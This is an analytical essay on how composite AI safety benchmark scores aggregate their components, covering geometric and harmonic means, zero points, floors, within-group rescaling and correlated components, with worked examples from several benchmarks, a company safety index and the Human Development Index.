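These are worst cases, since they assume perfect scores everywhere else. If the other components score 0.9, the lowest passing values at a pass mark of 0.8 rise to 0.50 for five components, 0.28 for ten and 0.09 for twenty. With five components, the test then works well, rejecting almost exactly the systems whose weak component is below the acceptable level of 0.5. With ten or twenty, it still passes clearly unacceptable systems. A harmonic mean helps somewhat: with perfect scores elsewhere and the same pass mark, its lowest passing values are 0.44, 0.29 and 0.17.

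An evaluator can raise the pass mark on a geometric mean to catch one moderately weak component, but with twenty components this also rejects uniformly good systems. To reject every system with a component below 0.5, the evaluator would need a pass mark of 0.5^(1/n), which is 0.87 for five components, 0.93 for ten and 0.97 for twenty. A pass mark of 0.97 would also reject a system that scores 0.95 on all twenty components.

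### Why dropping the root does not help

The raw product avoids dilution, since a component of 0.1 among any number of perfect ones gives 0.1. But small shortfalls accumulate. Five components of 0.95 multiply to 0.77, ten to 0.60 and twenty to 0.36. A system with one component at 0.36 and nineteen at 1.0 also scores 0.36, so the raw product cannot distinguish a system with no weak component from one with a serious weakness.

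The geometric mean cannot separate the two systems either. It is 0.95 for both, because their products are equal and so are the twentieth roots. An evaluator who reads only this high score may accept the weak system, and one who reads only the low raw product may reject the sound one.

*VAHBench* prefers the geometric mean because three equal components of x then give x instead of x³, which makes scores from benchmarks of different sizes easier to compare. The choice of rule also changes the incentives for whoever assembles the tests. Every test added to a raw product lowers the score or leaves it unchanged, so the most thoroughly tested system tends to look worst. A geometric mean rises whenever the system does better on an added test than its current score.

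The low raw product is correct if each component is the probability that one safeguard holds and the safeguards fail independently. In that case, 0.36 is the probability that all twenty hold. An operator who needs all of them to hold should worry about this number, even though each safeguard is good. The number still does not show whether to repair one safeguard or improve all twenty.

### Averages inside the product

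A component may itself be an average, so a weak dimension can be diluted more than you would expect from the number of components in the final formula. A zero inside that average does not by itself make the total zero.

The rule used within a component can therefore matter more than the rule used across components. In the next table, the overall score is always the geometric mean of five components, four of them perfect. Only the rule for combining the fifth component's ten sub-tests changes. Nine of those sub-tests score 1.

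| Rule inside the component | Overall score, failed sub-test at 0 | Overall score, weak sub-test at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0.95 |
| Harmonic mean | 0 | 0.88 |
| Minimum rule | 0 | 0.63 |

With an arithmetic mean inside the product, a component that fails completely is nearly indistinguishable from one that scores 0.1. A geometric mean shows the complete failure but dilutes the score of 0.1, because the benchmark in effect has fifty equal components.

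*ProMoral-Bench* has this structure. Its final score is the harmonic mean of moral competence and safety robustness. Safety robustness is itself the arithmetic mean of two rescaled rates, one for resisting jailbreaks and one for answering harmless requests. A prompting strategy that made a model refuse everything would get 1 on the first rate and 0 on the second, so its safety robustness would be 0.5. A strategy that made the model comply with everything would also get 0.5. With a moral competence of 0.9, either strategy would reach a final score of 0.64, close to the score of the fourth-ranked of the ten strategies in the study. The harmonic mean penalizes an imbalance between competence and safety, but not one between the two safety rates, because they have already been averaged.

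The order can also be reversed, with a product inside an average. *SafeRBench* measures the complexity of a response by the geometric mean of its length and its density per sentence. A density of 0 would make this measure 0, but because it is averaged with other indicators, as one of six for awareness, the overall safety score would fall by at most one twelfth.

### A leaderboard that is stricter inside its groups

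HiveTrace's GuardRate leaderboard scores filters that label requests as safe or harmful. For each dataset, it takes the harmonic mean of the share of safe requests that the filter lets through and the share of harmful requests that it catches. It then takes the harmonic mean across the datasets in each group of related tests, such as jailbreaks. It combines the groups with a geometric mean, which penalizes a low score less than a harmonic mean does.

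A hypothetical filter is tested on five groups of five datasets each. It scores 0.95 on every dataset but one, where it lets through 95% of safe requests but catches only 20% of harmful ones. GuardRate would score this dataset 0.33, its group 0.69 and the filter as a whole 0.89. Arithmetic means at all three levels would give 0.58, 0.88 and 0.94, and geometric means would give 0.44, 0.81 and 0.92. If the filter scored 0.95 on every dataset, its overall score would be 0.95 under all three methods. The failure therefore lowers the overall score about four times as much under GuardRate as it would with arithmetic means, though 0.89 still looks like a good score.

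The group score of 0.69 is more useful here because it points to the right family of tests. HiveTrace says that the weakest dataset defines the group score, which is true of a minimum but only roughly true of a harmonic mean. Nine datasets at 1.0 and one at 0.1 would give a group score of 0.53. HiveTrace also says that the geometric mean across groups penalizes imbalance more strongly. This is true compared with an arithmetic mean, but the geometric mean is more lenient than the harmonic mean used at the levels below.

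Two features of the leaderboard weaken this protection. Its scatter plot of false alarms against missed threats uses arithmetic means across datasets, so strong results on some datasets can offset a weak result on another. The final formula applies to groups with a score above 0. If this means that the calculation leaves out a group with a score of 0, a total failure would lower the final score less than a near-total one. HiveTrace warns that it publishes neither confidence intervals nor sample sizes, and that small differences in rank may mean nothing.

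### Company grades under three rules

The Future of Life Institute's safety index provides published grades on which to test the rules. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies. The institute converts letter grades to numbers on the US grade-point scale, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, with a C at 2.0 and a D at 1.0. The summer 2025 edition specifies that the average across the six domains is unweighted.

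The last three columns below are recalculated from the printed letter grades and are not the institute's own figures. They weight each domain equally and count an F as 0.

| Company | Published score | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.55 | 2.45 | 1.3 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.10 | 2.05 | 1.3 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.95 | 1.87 | 1.0 |
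| Meta | 1.32 | 1.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0 | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |

The arithmetic means are lower than the published scores because the letters are coarser than the numbers behind them. The Future of Life Institute averages the grades of seven reviewers and appears to round down to the nearest letter, since xAI's overall 0.65 counts as an F and a D- begins at 0.7. This loss of detail reverses the order of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, whose published scores are 0.01 apart.

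Google DeepMind has a D in Existential Safety, and its other grades run from C- to B-. Changing from the arithmetic to the geometric mean lowers its score from 1.95 to 1.87, which is still a C-. Anthropic and OpenAI each have a D+ in Existential Safety, and they would also keep their overall grades of C+ and C. For these three companies, a geometric mean would not help a reader who worried that the overall grades conceal weak preparation for extreme risks. The minimum rule would give Google DeepMind a D and both Anthropic and OpenAI a D+, so the difference between Anthropic and OpenAI would be lost.

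At the opposite extreme, Meta has a single F, also in Existential Safety, and its geometric mean is 0. If that F became a D-, the geometric mean would rise from 0 to 1.11, while the arithmetic mean would rise only from 1.05 to 1.17. Six of the nine companies tie at 0, including Mistral, which has five Fs.

In these data, a D barely lowers the geometric mean, while an F makes it zero regardless of the other grades. An F may stand for any reviewer average from 0 to just under 0.7, so Meta's geometric mean could be anywhere from 0 to about 1.1, even if its other five grades were exact. Replacing each zero with a small positive number would break the tie, but the scores would then depend largely on the number chosen.

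### Published comparisons of the rules

Few researchers have scored the same systems under several rules, and the available comparisons are only light tests of the geometric mean. *ProMoral-Bench* ranked strategies under a harmonic mean, an arithmetic mean, a geometric mean and a second harmonic mean that gives less weight to one nearly saturated task. Changing the rule moved no strategy by more than one place.

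The most lopsided strategy, Thought Experiment, takes a model through five rounds of questions and summaries before it answers. It scored 0.136 for moral competence and 0.647 for safety robustness. Its combined score was 0.224 under the harmonic mean, 0.296 under the geometric mean and 0.392 under the arithmetic mean, and it came ninth under all three. With only two components, the weak one makes up half of the score, so it is diluted very little. The next strategy above it had an arithmetic mean of 0.541, so Thought Experiment stayed ninth even under the most lenient rule.

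The rules did disagree in the middle of the table, where the geometric mean gave the same order as the arithmetic mean and the harmonic mean gave the opposite one. The First-Principles strategy scored 0.845 for competence and 0.348 for safety, the lowest safety score of the ten strategies. Value-Grounded scored 0.686 for competence and 0.396 for safety. The harmonic mean ranks Value-Grounded higher, by 0.502 to 0.493, while the geometric mean ranks First-Principles higher, by 0.542 to 0.521. These margins are well within the study's confidence intervals, so neither order is reliable. The scores still show that a product can rank the less safe of two candidates higher in measured data as well as in invented examples.

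*ProMoral-Bench* did not try the minimum rule, but its published component scores show that ranking the strategies by the lower of their two scores would also move none of them more than one place from the harmonic ranking. The ranking is probably stable because the three best strategies overall are also the three best on competence and among the four best on safety, so any reasonable rule puts them first. Changing the relative weight of competence and safety had more effect on the ranking of the models. Claude Sonnet 4 came second of four when the formula favored competence and last when it favored safety.

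*EcoAlign* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested a case in which dilution is a more immediate danger. Its method guides the reasoning of models that process both images and text. The model gives each reasoning step a safety score from −1 to 1, and the method discards any step below 0. A line of reasoning then receives the safety score of its lowest-scoring step. The researchers chose this rule because they had seen GPT-4o give instructions for fraud or hacking and finish with harmless advice about studying network security. Averaging the step scores, or checking only the last step, could make such an answer look safe.

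They then replaced the lowest step with the average step or the last step and measured how safe the resulting answers were. The lowest-step rule gave the safest answers on all five models. It scored 0.93 against the last-step rule's 0.85 for Qwen-VL-Max, 0.88 against 0.78 for Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and 0.92 against 0.84 for GPT-4o. Cheng and colleagues put the typical gap at 10 to 14 points, which is larger than the gap in two of these three examples. The evidence supports a strict rule for steps, where one bad step can spoil the whole, but the experiment did not include a geometric mean. It also tested how well each rule steers a model, which is a different use from reporting a score to a buyer or regulator.

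*EcoAlign* does multiply at the next level up. It selects the line of reasoning with the highest value of safety × utility / cost, where utility is the sum of the usefulness scores of all steps and can exceed 1. At equal cost, a line with a safety of 0.2 and a utility of 10 ties with one that has a safety of 0.8 and a utility of 2.5. Because utility has no upper limit, there is no cap on compensation, and enough usefulness can make up for any safety score above 0.

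## How does the choice of zero change a product score?

System D has four components at 1.0 and one at 0.3. Its geometric mean is 0.79, so it ranks above System B, whose five components are all 0.7. This order depends on the zero point, the raw measurement that the evaluator maps to 0. Suppose the evaluator decides that 0.25 is as bad as total failure and rescales every component so that 0.25 becomes 0 and 1 stays 1. D's weak component drops from 0.3 to 0.07, and B's components from 0.7 to 0.6. The geometric mean is now 0.58 for D and 0.60 for B, so B ranks first, although neither system has changed. The arithmetic mean still ranks D first, at 0.81 to B's 0.60.

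### Scales with and without a true zero

On a ratio scale, zero means none of the measured property. Four kilograms is twice the weight of two kilograms, and the ratio is the same in pounds. On an interval scale, equal differences have equal meaning, but the zero is a convention. Zero degrees Celsius is the freezing point of water, not an absence of heat. Calling 20°C twice as hot as 10°C makes no sense, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50.

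The geometric mean treats every halving of a component alike, so it is meaningful only if "half as much" is meaningful for that component, which requires a true zero.

Judges' ratings often lack a natural zero. Suppose a judge rates a system 1, 5, 5 and 5 on four dimensions, where 1 is the worst rating and 5 is the best. Dividing each rating by 5 gives components of 0.2, 1, 1 and 1, with a geometric mean of 0.67. Subtracting 1 from each rating and dividing by 4, so that the lowest possible rating becomes 0, gives components of 0, 1, 1 and 1, with a geometric mean of 0. The arithmetic mean falls only from 0.80 to 0.75.

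The ranking can change too. A system with four ratings of 3 scores 0.60 under the first conversion and 0.50 under the second. The geometric mean ranks it below the lopsided system under the first conversion and above it under the second, while the arithmetic mean ranks the lopsided system first both times.

The right conversion depends on what a rating of 1 means. It should become 0 if it means that the system has no protection at all on that dimension, but 0 is too harsh if the judge only found the answers poor. A five-point scale may also not be an interval scale, because the step from 1 to 2 can involve a much larger change in harm than the step from 4 to 5. In that case, the arithmetic mean is questionable as well.

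Reversing a scale can also remove a true zero. On a harm scale from 0 to 3, a 0 plausibly means no harm. If the evaluator reverses the scale so that higher means safer, 0 now corresponds to a harm rating of 3, which is an arbitrary endpoint.

Pass rates are better suited to multiplication. If a component is the share of adversarial prompts that a system handles safely, 0 means that it handled none of them safely. But that zero depends on the set of prompts, and a system would reach it sooner on a harder set. On a multiple-choice test with four options per question, a system that guesses at random gets about 25% right, so an accuracy of 0.30 is only slightly better than no knowledge. If four other components are at 0.9, the geometric mean is 0.72 with the raw accuracy, but 0.53 if the evaluator rescales accuracy so that the guessing rate counts as 0.

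### Which rankings survive a change of units?

In *Meaningful environmental indices* (2004), the economists Ebert and Welsch studied which formulas give rankings that do not depend on the choice of units. The geometric mean does so when each quantity has a true zero and its own unit, and the arithmetic mean does so when all the measurements share one interval scale, such as temperature.

*Indikatoren der Umweltqualität* (Ebert and Welsch, 2003) illustrates the first case with two polluted waters. Water A contains 0.08 milligrams of phosphorus and 0.12 grams of suspended solids per litre. Water B contains 0.14 milligrams and 0.09 grams. Multiplying gives 0.0096 for A and 0.0126 for B, so B ranks as more polluted. With both pollutants in milligrams, the products are 9.6 and 12.6, and B still ranks as more polluted. Adding gives 0.20 for A and 0.23 for B in the original units, but 120.08 and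 90.14 in milligrams, so the change of units makes A rank as more polluted.

For temperatures, the choice of zero can change which day has the higher product, but not which has the higher arithmetic mean. The article compares a day when it is 20°C in Berlin and 27.5°C in New York with a day when it is 30°C and 18°C. The second day has the higher mean on any scale, as long as both cities use the same one. The product is higher on the first day in Celsius (550 to 540), but higher on the second in kelvins, which start at absolute zero (88,262 to 88,136).

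The same algebra applies to safety components:

| Change to the components | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply each by its own positive constant | Ranking can change | Ranking stays | Ranking can change |
| Add a separate constant to each | Ranking stays | Ranking can change | Ranking can change |
| Multiply all by one positive constant and add another to all | Ranking stays | Ranking can change | Ranking stays |

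An evaluator who uses a geometric mean can therefore divide one component by 5 and another by 10 without affecting the ranking, though a fixed pass mark would need adjusting. Moving a component's zero, however, can change the ranking. Under the arithmetic mean, moving a zero leaves the ranking the same, but changing one component's unit can alter it, because stretching a component's scale has the same effect as giving it more weight.

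Min-max rescaling sets both a zero and a unit for each component, so it can affect comparisons based on either the arithmetic or the geometric mean. Ebert and Welsch call the choice of such a normalization arbitrary and warn that different choices can lead to different comparisons.

### The Human Development Index and its lower bound

The best-documented dispute over a zero point concerns the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published since 1990. The index combines a country's life expectancy, schooling and the logarithm of its income per person. UNDP rescales each dimension by subtracting a fixed lower bound, which is the zero point, and dividing by the difference between the upper and lower bounds.

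The HDI was the arithmetic mean of its three components until the 2010 Human Development Report switched to the geometric mean. Anand (2018) quotes UNDP's reasons in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, a critical review. UNDP wanted to end "perfect substitutability" between dimensions, make the index directly reflect poor performance in any of them, and ensure that no change in a dimension went unnoticed. Many designers of AI safety scores now give similar reasons for multiplying.

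Zimbabwe's income, adjusted for prices, was $176 per person. The income scale was logarithmic and ran from $163, Zimbabwe's own figure for 2008, to $108,211. Zimbabwe's income component was therefore 0.01. Its Human Development Index (HDI) was 0.14, the lowest in the world.

Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, calculated how the new formula implicitly traded income against life expectancy. In Zimbabwe, an extra year of life expectancy was worth $0.51 of annual income per person, so a policy that raised annual income by 52 cents per person and lowered life expectancy by a year would have counted as progress in human development. An extra year was worth $5.51 in Liberia and about $9,000 in the richest countries.

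The lower bound enters this calculation directly. Under the geometric mean, the dollar value of an extra year is the income times the natural logarithm of (income / lower bound), divided by the number of years by which life expectancy exceeds its own lower bound of 20. With Zimbabwe's life expectancy of 47, this is 176 × 0.077 / 27, or about $0.50, which matches Ravallion's figure apart from rounding. Repeating the calculation with a lower bound of $100, and with the arithmetic mean, shows how much depends on the zero:

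| Lower bound for income | Value of a year, arithmetic mean | Value of a year, geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| $163 | $18.10 | $0.50 |
| $100 | $19.50 | $3.70 |

Moving the zero by $63 multiplies the value of a year of life by more than seven under the geometric mean, but raises it by only about 8% under the arithmetic mean. The same move would also raise Zimbabwe's HDI from 0.14 to about 0.27. Ravallion attributes the fall in the value of longevity mainly to the change of formula, and adds that different bounds would have made the fall smaller. The table supports both points.

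In a World Bank blog post, *How can Zimbabwe avoid having the world's worst Human Development Index?*, Ravallion calculated what Zimbabwe would need to match the next-lowest country, the Democratic Republic of Congo, which scored 0.24. Zimbabwe would need a life expectancy of 154 years, 41 years of schooling, or an income of $240. Their index now made income the only realistic way for Zimbabwe to improve its score, although the Human Development Reports had long argued against treating economic growth as the main measure of success.

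Anand gives an extreme example with components of 0.5 for life expectancy, 0.4 for schooling and 0 for income. If life expectancy rises to 0.8, the arithmetic mean rises from 0.3 to 0.4, but the geometric mean stays at 0. UNDP wanted to prevent changes from going unnoticed in this way.

If a safety component near 0 means that a safeguard has almost stopped working, an evaluator may well still want that component to dominate the score, so that every other improvement counts for little until someone repairs the safeguard. Zimbabwe's income, by contrast, was extremely low, but it scored near 0 only because UNDP had set the zero at almost the same amount.

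### The defence of the index

Francisco Rodríguez answered the criticism for UNDP. According to Ravallion, in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, Rodríguez argued that trade-offs such as the price of a year of life were irrelevant to the HDI and that calculating them was "incorrect". He also defended the new formula by saying that the old one had allowed perfect substitution. Ravallion replied that these arguments conflict, because the degree of substitution in an index depends on its trade-offs.

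Ravallion is right about the conflict. The defence is more plausible if it covers only rankings, since an index can rank countries reasonably well even if its exchange rates would be a terrible guide to policy. But governments watch the HDI, and a developer who trains a system to raise its safety score is using the score's exchange rates, whether or not the designer intended this.

*Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2012) proposes an alternative, based on earlier work by Chakravarty, that keeps substitution between dimensions imperfect. Chakravarty's index applies diminishing returns to each dimension separately and then adds the results, so a low income no longer reduces the value of a longer life.

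In a later paper, *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution*, Zambrano agrees that the Chakravarty indices have more sensible trade-offs than the HDI, but finds that the HDI ranks countries more sensibly. He traces each fault to particular assumptions behind the formulas and suggests removing those assumptions, with the public helping to decide what the trade-offs should be. What counts as a sensible ranking is partly a matter of judgment, so this finding does not fully vindicate the HDI, but it does suggest that a ranking which looks right is poor evidence that the trade-offs behind it are right.

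Zimbabwe was also an extreme case. Ghislandi, Sanderson and Scherbov (2018), in *A Simple Measure of Human Development*, repeated the calculation for four countries with UNDP's 2016 method. A year of life expectancy was worth 6.2% of income per person in Haiti and 9.3% in Austria, compared with less than 0.3% in Zimbabwe in 2010. It was still worth less in the poorer countries, but the difference was far smaller.

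### A floor sets the penalty

Many designers avoid zero scores by adding a floor, a small positive number that stands in for 0. This lets them take logarithms, but it also determines how heavily the score penalizes a complete failure. For three equally weighted components of 1, 1 and 0:

| Floor | Geometric mean |
|---|---|
| No floor | 0 |
| 0.000000001 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 0.05 | 0.37 |

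A floor of 0.05 gives a system with one failed component and two perfect ones more than a third of the maximum score. With one failed component and nine perfect ones, the same floor gives 0.74. An evaluator could instead derive the floor from the highest score that a system with a failed component should receive. If that score is 0.1 and there are three components, the floor must be at most 0.1³, or 0.001.

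UNDP's Gender Inequality Index, which also uses geometric means, treats a parliament with no women as if it had 0.1% women. UNDP argued that a geometric mean cannot have zero values and that women in such countries still have some political influence. Anand objects that the geometric mean of a set that includes 0 is 0, and only the logarithm of 0 is undefined. He adds that if women's influence outside parliament matters, UNDP should measure it for every country. He also asks why the replacement should be 0.1% and not 0.01% or 0.001%.

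Anand credits the economist Amartya Sen with pointing out a "horrendous discontinuity" that arises when a designer replaces only exact zeros. If the components are 1, 1 and x, and 0.05 replaces a zero, the geometric mean falls from 0.37 to 0.10 as x falls from 0.05 to 0.001. When x reaches 0, the score jumps back to 0.37, so a system that fails every test prompt outranks one that passes one in a thousand.

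A designer can avoid the jump in two ways. One is to raise every value below the floor to the floor, which makes those values tie. The other is to compress the whole scale so that it starts at the floor, which keeps the values in order but slightly changes every other component.

Anand quotes Alkire and Foster, who proposed UNDP's inequality-adjusted index, as saying that different replacements for zero changed the rankings. They recommended choosing the replacement by "normative logic", with sensitivity tests as a guide. Anand calls the practice a fudge. He argues that if a zero is valid, the designer should either accept a score of 0 or give up the geometric mean. Dropping the zero observations is no better, because the index then no longer describes the full data set.

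His argument is convincing when the true value is known to be zero, as with seats in parliament, but weaker for a small safety test, where a result of 0 may be due to sampling error.

### How two AI indices handle zeros

*The Token Efficiency Index* and the image-safety benchmark SPQR both rescale scores within the group they test, which creates zeros, and then add floors of very different sizes.

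*The Token Efficiency Index* scores 39 organizations on three metrics and gives the worst organization on each metric a 0. When calculating the geometric mean, the software raises any value below 0.000000001 to that number, which the paper says has "negligible effect on other scores". This is correct for the other organizations, but one that comes last on a metric can have a geometric mean of at most 0.001, even if it comes first on the other two. Its arithmetic mean in that case would be 0.67.

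The consequences are limited, because the index uses the geometric mean only to check its simple average and calculates its headline score another way. But the rescaling weakens that check, since an organization can rank very differently under the two means just because it came last on one metric, however narrowly.

*SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025) compares methods for making image generators safer. Its score is the harmonic mean of safety, adherence to the prompt, image quality and robustness, which here means how well safety holds up after someone trains the model further on harmless images. Image quality is based on the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how much generated images differ statistically from real ones. *SPQR* rescales FID between the worst and best methods in the group, then compresses the scale to run from a floor ε to 1 − ε so that the worst method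 does not get 0.

They give 0.001 as an example of ε, but their published results fit a floor of 0.05, since quality among methods tested on the same model ranges from 0.050 for the worst, EraseDiff, to 0.950 for the best. EraseDiff's overall score in the main test is 0.166. It would fall to 0.038 with a quality of 0.01, and to 0.004 with a quality of 0.001. The harmonic mean is even more sensitive to the floor than the geometric mean, because near 0 its score is almost proportional to the lowest component.

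EraseDiff ranks last of eleven methods at any of these floors, but it swapped places with FMN, the method just above it, when Alam and colleagues replaced the group's own range with a fixed FID range from 0 to 400. The position of the zero therefore affects the ranking more than the size of the floor does. EraseDiff produces poor images but scores 0.988 for safety and 0.726 for robustness. FMN scores 0.770 for quality and 0.884 for safety, but only 0.149 for robustness, because its safety largely collapsed after further training.

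No other methods changed places in that test, and the top three stayed the same, so the benchmark's main conclusions do not depend on the choice of zero. EraseDiff's low quality score was also at least partly deserved. Further training reduced its FID by 217 points, by far the largest improvement in the group, so its FID must have started at 217 or more. Alam and colleagues advise reading the overall score alongside its four components, and they consider the ranking more meaningful than the absolute numbers.

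### When the worst acceptable system gets a zero

When scores are rescaled within a group, where zero falls on the scale depends on the other systems in the group. The table covers three systems scored on jailbreak resistance and privacy, all of which meet the acceptable level of 0.5 on both. It gives their geometric means without rescaling, with rescaling among the three, and with rescaling after a very weak fourth system joins the group.

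| System | Components | Not rescaled | Rescaled among E, F and G | Rescaled after H joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.90, 0.95 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.95 |
| F | 0.92, 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| G | 0.98, 0.55 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.73 |
| H | 0.10, 0.10 | 0.10 | – | 0 |

E would ordinarily be judged the best system because it handles 90% of jailbreak attempts safely, only two percentage points fewer than F, and has much better privacy. But 0.90 is the lowest jailbreak resistance among the three, so it becomes 0, and E ties for last place. F wins because it is not the worst at anything. Adding H to the comparison moves E from last place to first, even though E's behavior hasn't changed.

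The arithmetic mean changes less. Among the first three systems, E and G each score 0.50 and F scores 0.19. After H joins, E scores 0.95 and F and G each score about 0.76. E stays at the top, but adding a competitor quadruples F's score.

*The Token Efficiency Index* contains an even sharper jump. If all organizations tie on a metric, rescaling would divide by zero, so the software gives each of them 0.5. If one organization then falls behind by the smallest measurable amount, it gets 0 and the other 38 get 1. A geometric mean would then reduce that organization's overall score to 0 because of this tiny difference.

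Rescaling scores within a group can also hide a weakness that every system shares. If jailbreak resistance ranges from 0.05 to 0.10, the system at 0.10 gets a component score of 1, even though nine in ten attacks on it succeed. Multiplying by 1 does not lower the product, so the system is not penalized for that weakness.

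## What goes wrong when the components are correlated?

Composite score formulas use only each component's value, so they give the same result whether or not the components are related. Safety components often are related, which causes three problems. If two components measure nearly the same thing, the score counts it twice. If two safeguards fail on the same prompts, the product of their pass rates is not the probability that both hold. If an evaluator estimates several components from one test sample, an unrepresentative sample can distort all of them together, so the composite is less certain than it appears.

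### Counting the same thing twice

Suppose a system scores 0.9 for refusing harmful requests and 0.1 for protecting private data. Its geometric mean is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.30. The evaluator then adds two more refusal tests, so similar to the first that the system scores 0.9 on both. The geometric mean rises to (0.9³ × 0.1)^(1/4) = 0.52, although the system hasn't changed and the evaluator has learned nothing new about it.

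Repeating a component has the same effect as giving it more weight. Refusal had half the weight at first and now has three quarters. Repeating the weak component lowers the score instead:

| Rule | One refusal test, one privacy test | Three refusal tests, one privacy test | One refusal test, three privacy tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Geometric mean | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
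| Harmonic mean | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Raw product | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.0009 |
| Minimum rule | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Adding exact copies of a component affects every rule except the minimum. Adding easy tests dilutes a weak component in much the same way, but near-copies are harder to spot than easy tests because each may be a demanding, well-made test.

The composite in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* has this fault, as its author points out. It is the geometric mean of four components, each rescaled within the group of twelve models:

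- the attack success rate on requests wrapped in published jailbreak prompts
- the share of answers that neither clearly refuse nor clearly comply
- the rise in the attack success rate from plain requests to wrapped ones
- the gap between the attack success rates for cybercrime and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics

Across the twelve models, the rise correlates with the wrapped attack success rate at 0.996, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. This is because the rise is the wrapped rate minus the plain rate, and the plain rates range only from 1.8% to 16.8%, while the wrapped rates range from 9.4% to 70.8%, so the subtraction changes little. Attack success therefore has about half the weight in the composite, instead of the third it would have without the rise.

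Removing the rise and recalculating the composite from the published figures changes the scores only slightly. Mixtral-8x7B goes from about 58 to about 62 out of 100, Phi-3.5-mini from 78 to 79, and Llama-3.1-70B from 84 to 83. Mixtral gains the most because attack success is its weakest dimension and the original score counts it twice. Double counting does little harm here because models that resist attacks well also tend to do well on the other components. It would matter more for a system with uneven scores, like the one with good refusals and poor privacy.

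The study's preferred measure of the rise for comparing models is instead the change in the log-odds that an attack succeeds. This depends less on a model's starting level, so it would be a less redundant component. It would still overlap with the wrapped attack success rate, since the two correlate at about 0.81 in the published figures.

Two components can be highly correlated without either being redundant. Two safeguards may correlate across models because careful developers build both well. The next model may have only one of them, and an evaluator who has dropped the test for the other will not find out. The components' definitions help to show whether one is redundant. The rise is calculated from the attack success rate, so the two can hardly diverge, whereas privacy and refusal easily can. For components that could diverge, it seems safer to put them in one group with a fixed total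 weight than to delete one.

### Benchmarks that reward opposite behavior

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, studied how eight safety benchmarks relate to one another across a large set of language models. They used item response theory, a method from human testing that estimates each test-taker's ability, each question's difficulty, and how sharply the question separates weaker test-takers from stronger ones. They treated the models as test-takers, estimated one ability per model on each benchmark, and then looked for a small number of underlying traits that could explain the correlations among the eight abilities.

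A single trait explained 47% of the variation between models, and three traits explained 77%. The researchers called the three traits refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Some of their statistical criteria favor two traits over three, but none supports just one. An evaluator who combines these eight benchmarks therefore has far fewer than eight separate pieces of evidence. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test whether a model refuses harmful requests, correlate at 0.89. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues object to unweighted averages partly because such averages give extra weight to any behavior that several benchmarks cover.

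OR-Bench-Hard rewards a model for answering harmless requests that look harmful. Models that do well on the two refusal benchmarks tend to do badly on it, with correlations of −0.67 and −0.77. The two refusal benchmarks have a correlation of 0.89 with each other, so the mean signed correlation across the three pairs is −0.18. When the researchers reversed OR-Bench-Hard, so that refusing counted in a model's favor, the mean rose to 0.78. A test of 25 selected questions also reproduced the composite's ranking of models much better, with the rank correlation rising from 0.79 to 0.96.

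Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard score makes the composite more consistent, but the composite then measures strictness. A model that refused every request, including harmless ones, would get the top score. An evaluator who regards over-refusal as a defect should leave OR-Bench-Hard as it is and accept that it conflicts with the other two benchmarks. A negative correlation can mean that someone scored a component backwards, but it can also come from a real trade-off that the composite should reflect.

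A simplified example shows how double counting affects such a trade-off. Suppose a developer can adjust only a model's strictness. The model refuses a share x of harmful requests and answers a share 1 − x of harmless ones. With one benchmark for each behavior, the arithmetic mean is always 0.5, so the developer has no reason to prefer one setting over another. The geometric mean, √(x(1 − x)), is highest at x = 0.5.

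Now the evaluator adds a second benchmark for refusing harmful requests, on which the model also scores x. The arithmetic mean becomes (1 + x) / 3, which is highest when the model refuses everything. The geometric mean becomes (x²(1 − x))^(1/3), which is highest at x = 2/3. The extra benchmark gives the developer a reason to make the model refuse more under both rules, but a model that refuses everything still scores 0 under the geometric mean. If the evaluator first averages the two refusal benchmarks into one component, the geometric mean is again highest at x = 0.5.

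### When safeguards fail on the same prompts

A product of pass rates is the chance that every safeguard holds only if the safeguards fail independently. Otherwise it needs a correction. Let X be 1 when the first safeguard handles a prompt safely and 0 when it fails, and define Y in the same way for the second. The average of X over all prompts, written E[X], is the first safeguard's pass rate. The average of the product XY is the share of prompts on which both hold:

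E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

The last term is the covariance. It is positive if the safeguards tend to fail together, negative if they tend to fail on different prompts, and zero if they are independent. The identity also holds for graded scores, including those that multiply severity by probability.

Without the covariance, the two pass rates p and q only narrow the answer to a range:

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ share of prompts on which both hold ≤ min(p, q)

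Two safeguards can both hold on at most the share of prompts where the weaker one holds. That share is lowest when the safeguards never fail on the same prompt, unless they fail so often that some failures must overlap. If each safeguard holds on 90% of prompts, multiplying the rates gives 0.81, while the true share of prompts where both hold lies between 0.80 and 0.90.

The same reasoning applies to failures. Two safeguards that each fail 10% of the time have a product of 1%, but the true rate of joint failure can be anything from 0% to 10%. For outcomes of 0 and 1, the covariance is the correlation times the square root of p(1 − p)q(1 − q), which is 0.09 here. A correlation of 0.3 adds 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.027 to the product:

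| Correlation between the safeguards | Both hold | Both fail |
|---|---|---|
| −0.11, the lowest possible | 80.0% | 0% |
| 0 | 81.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.3 | 83.7% | 3.7% |
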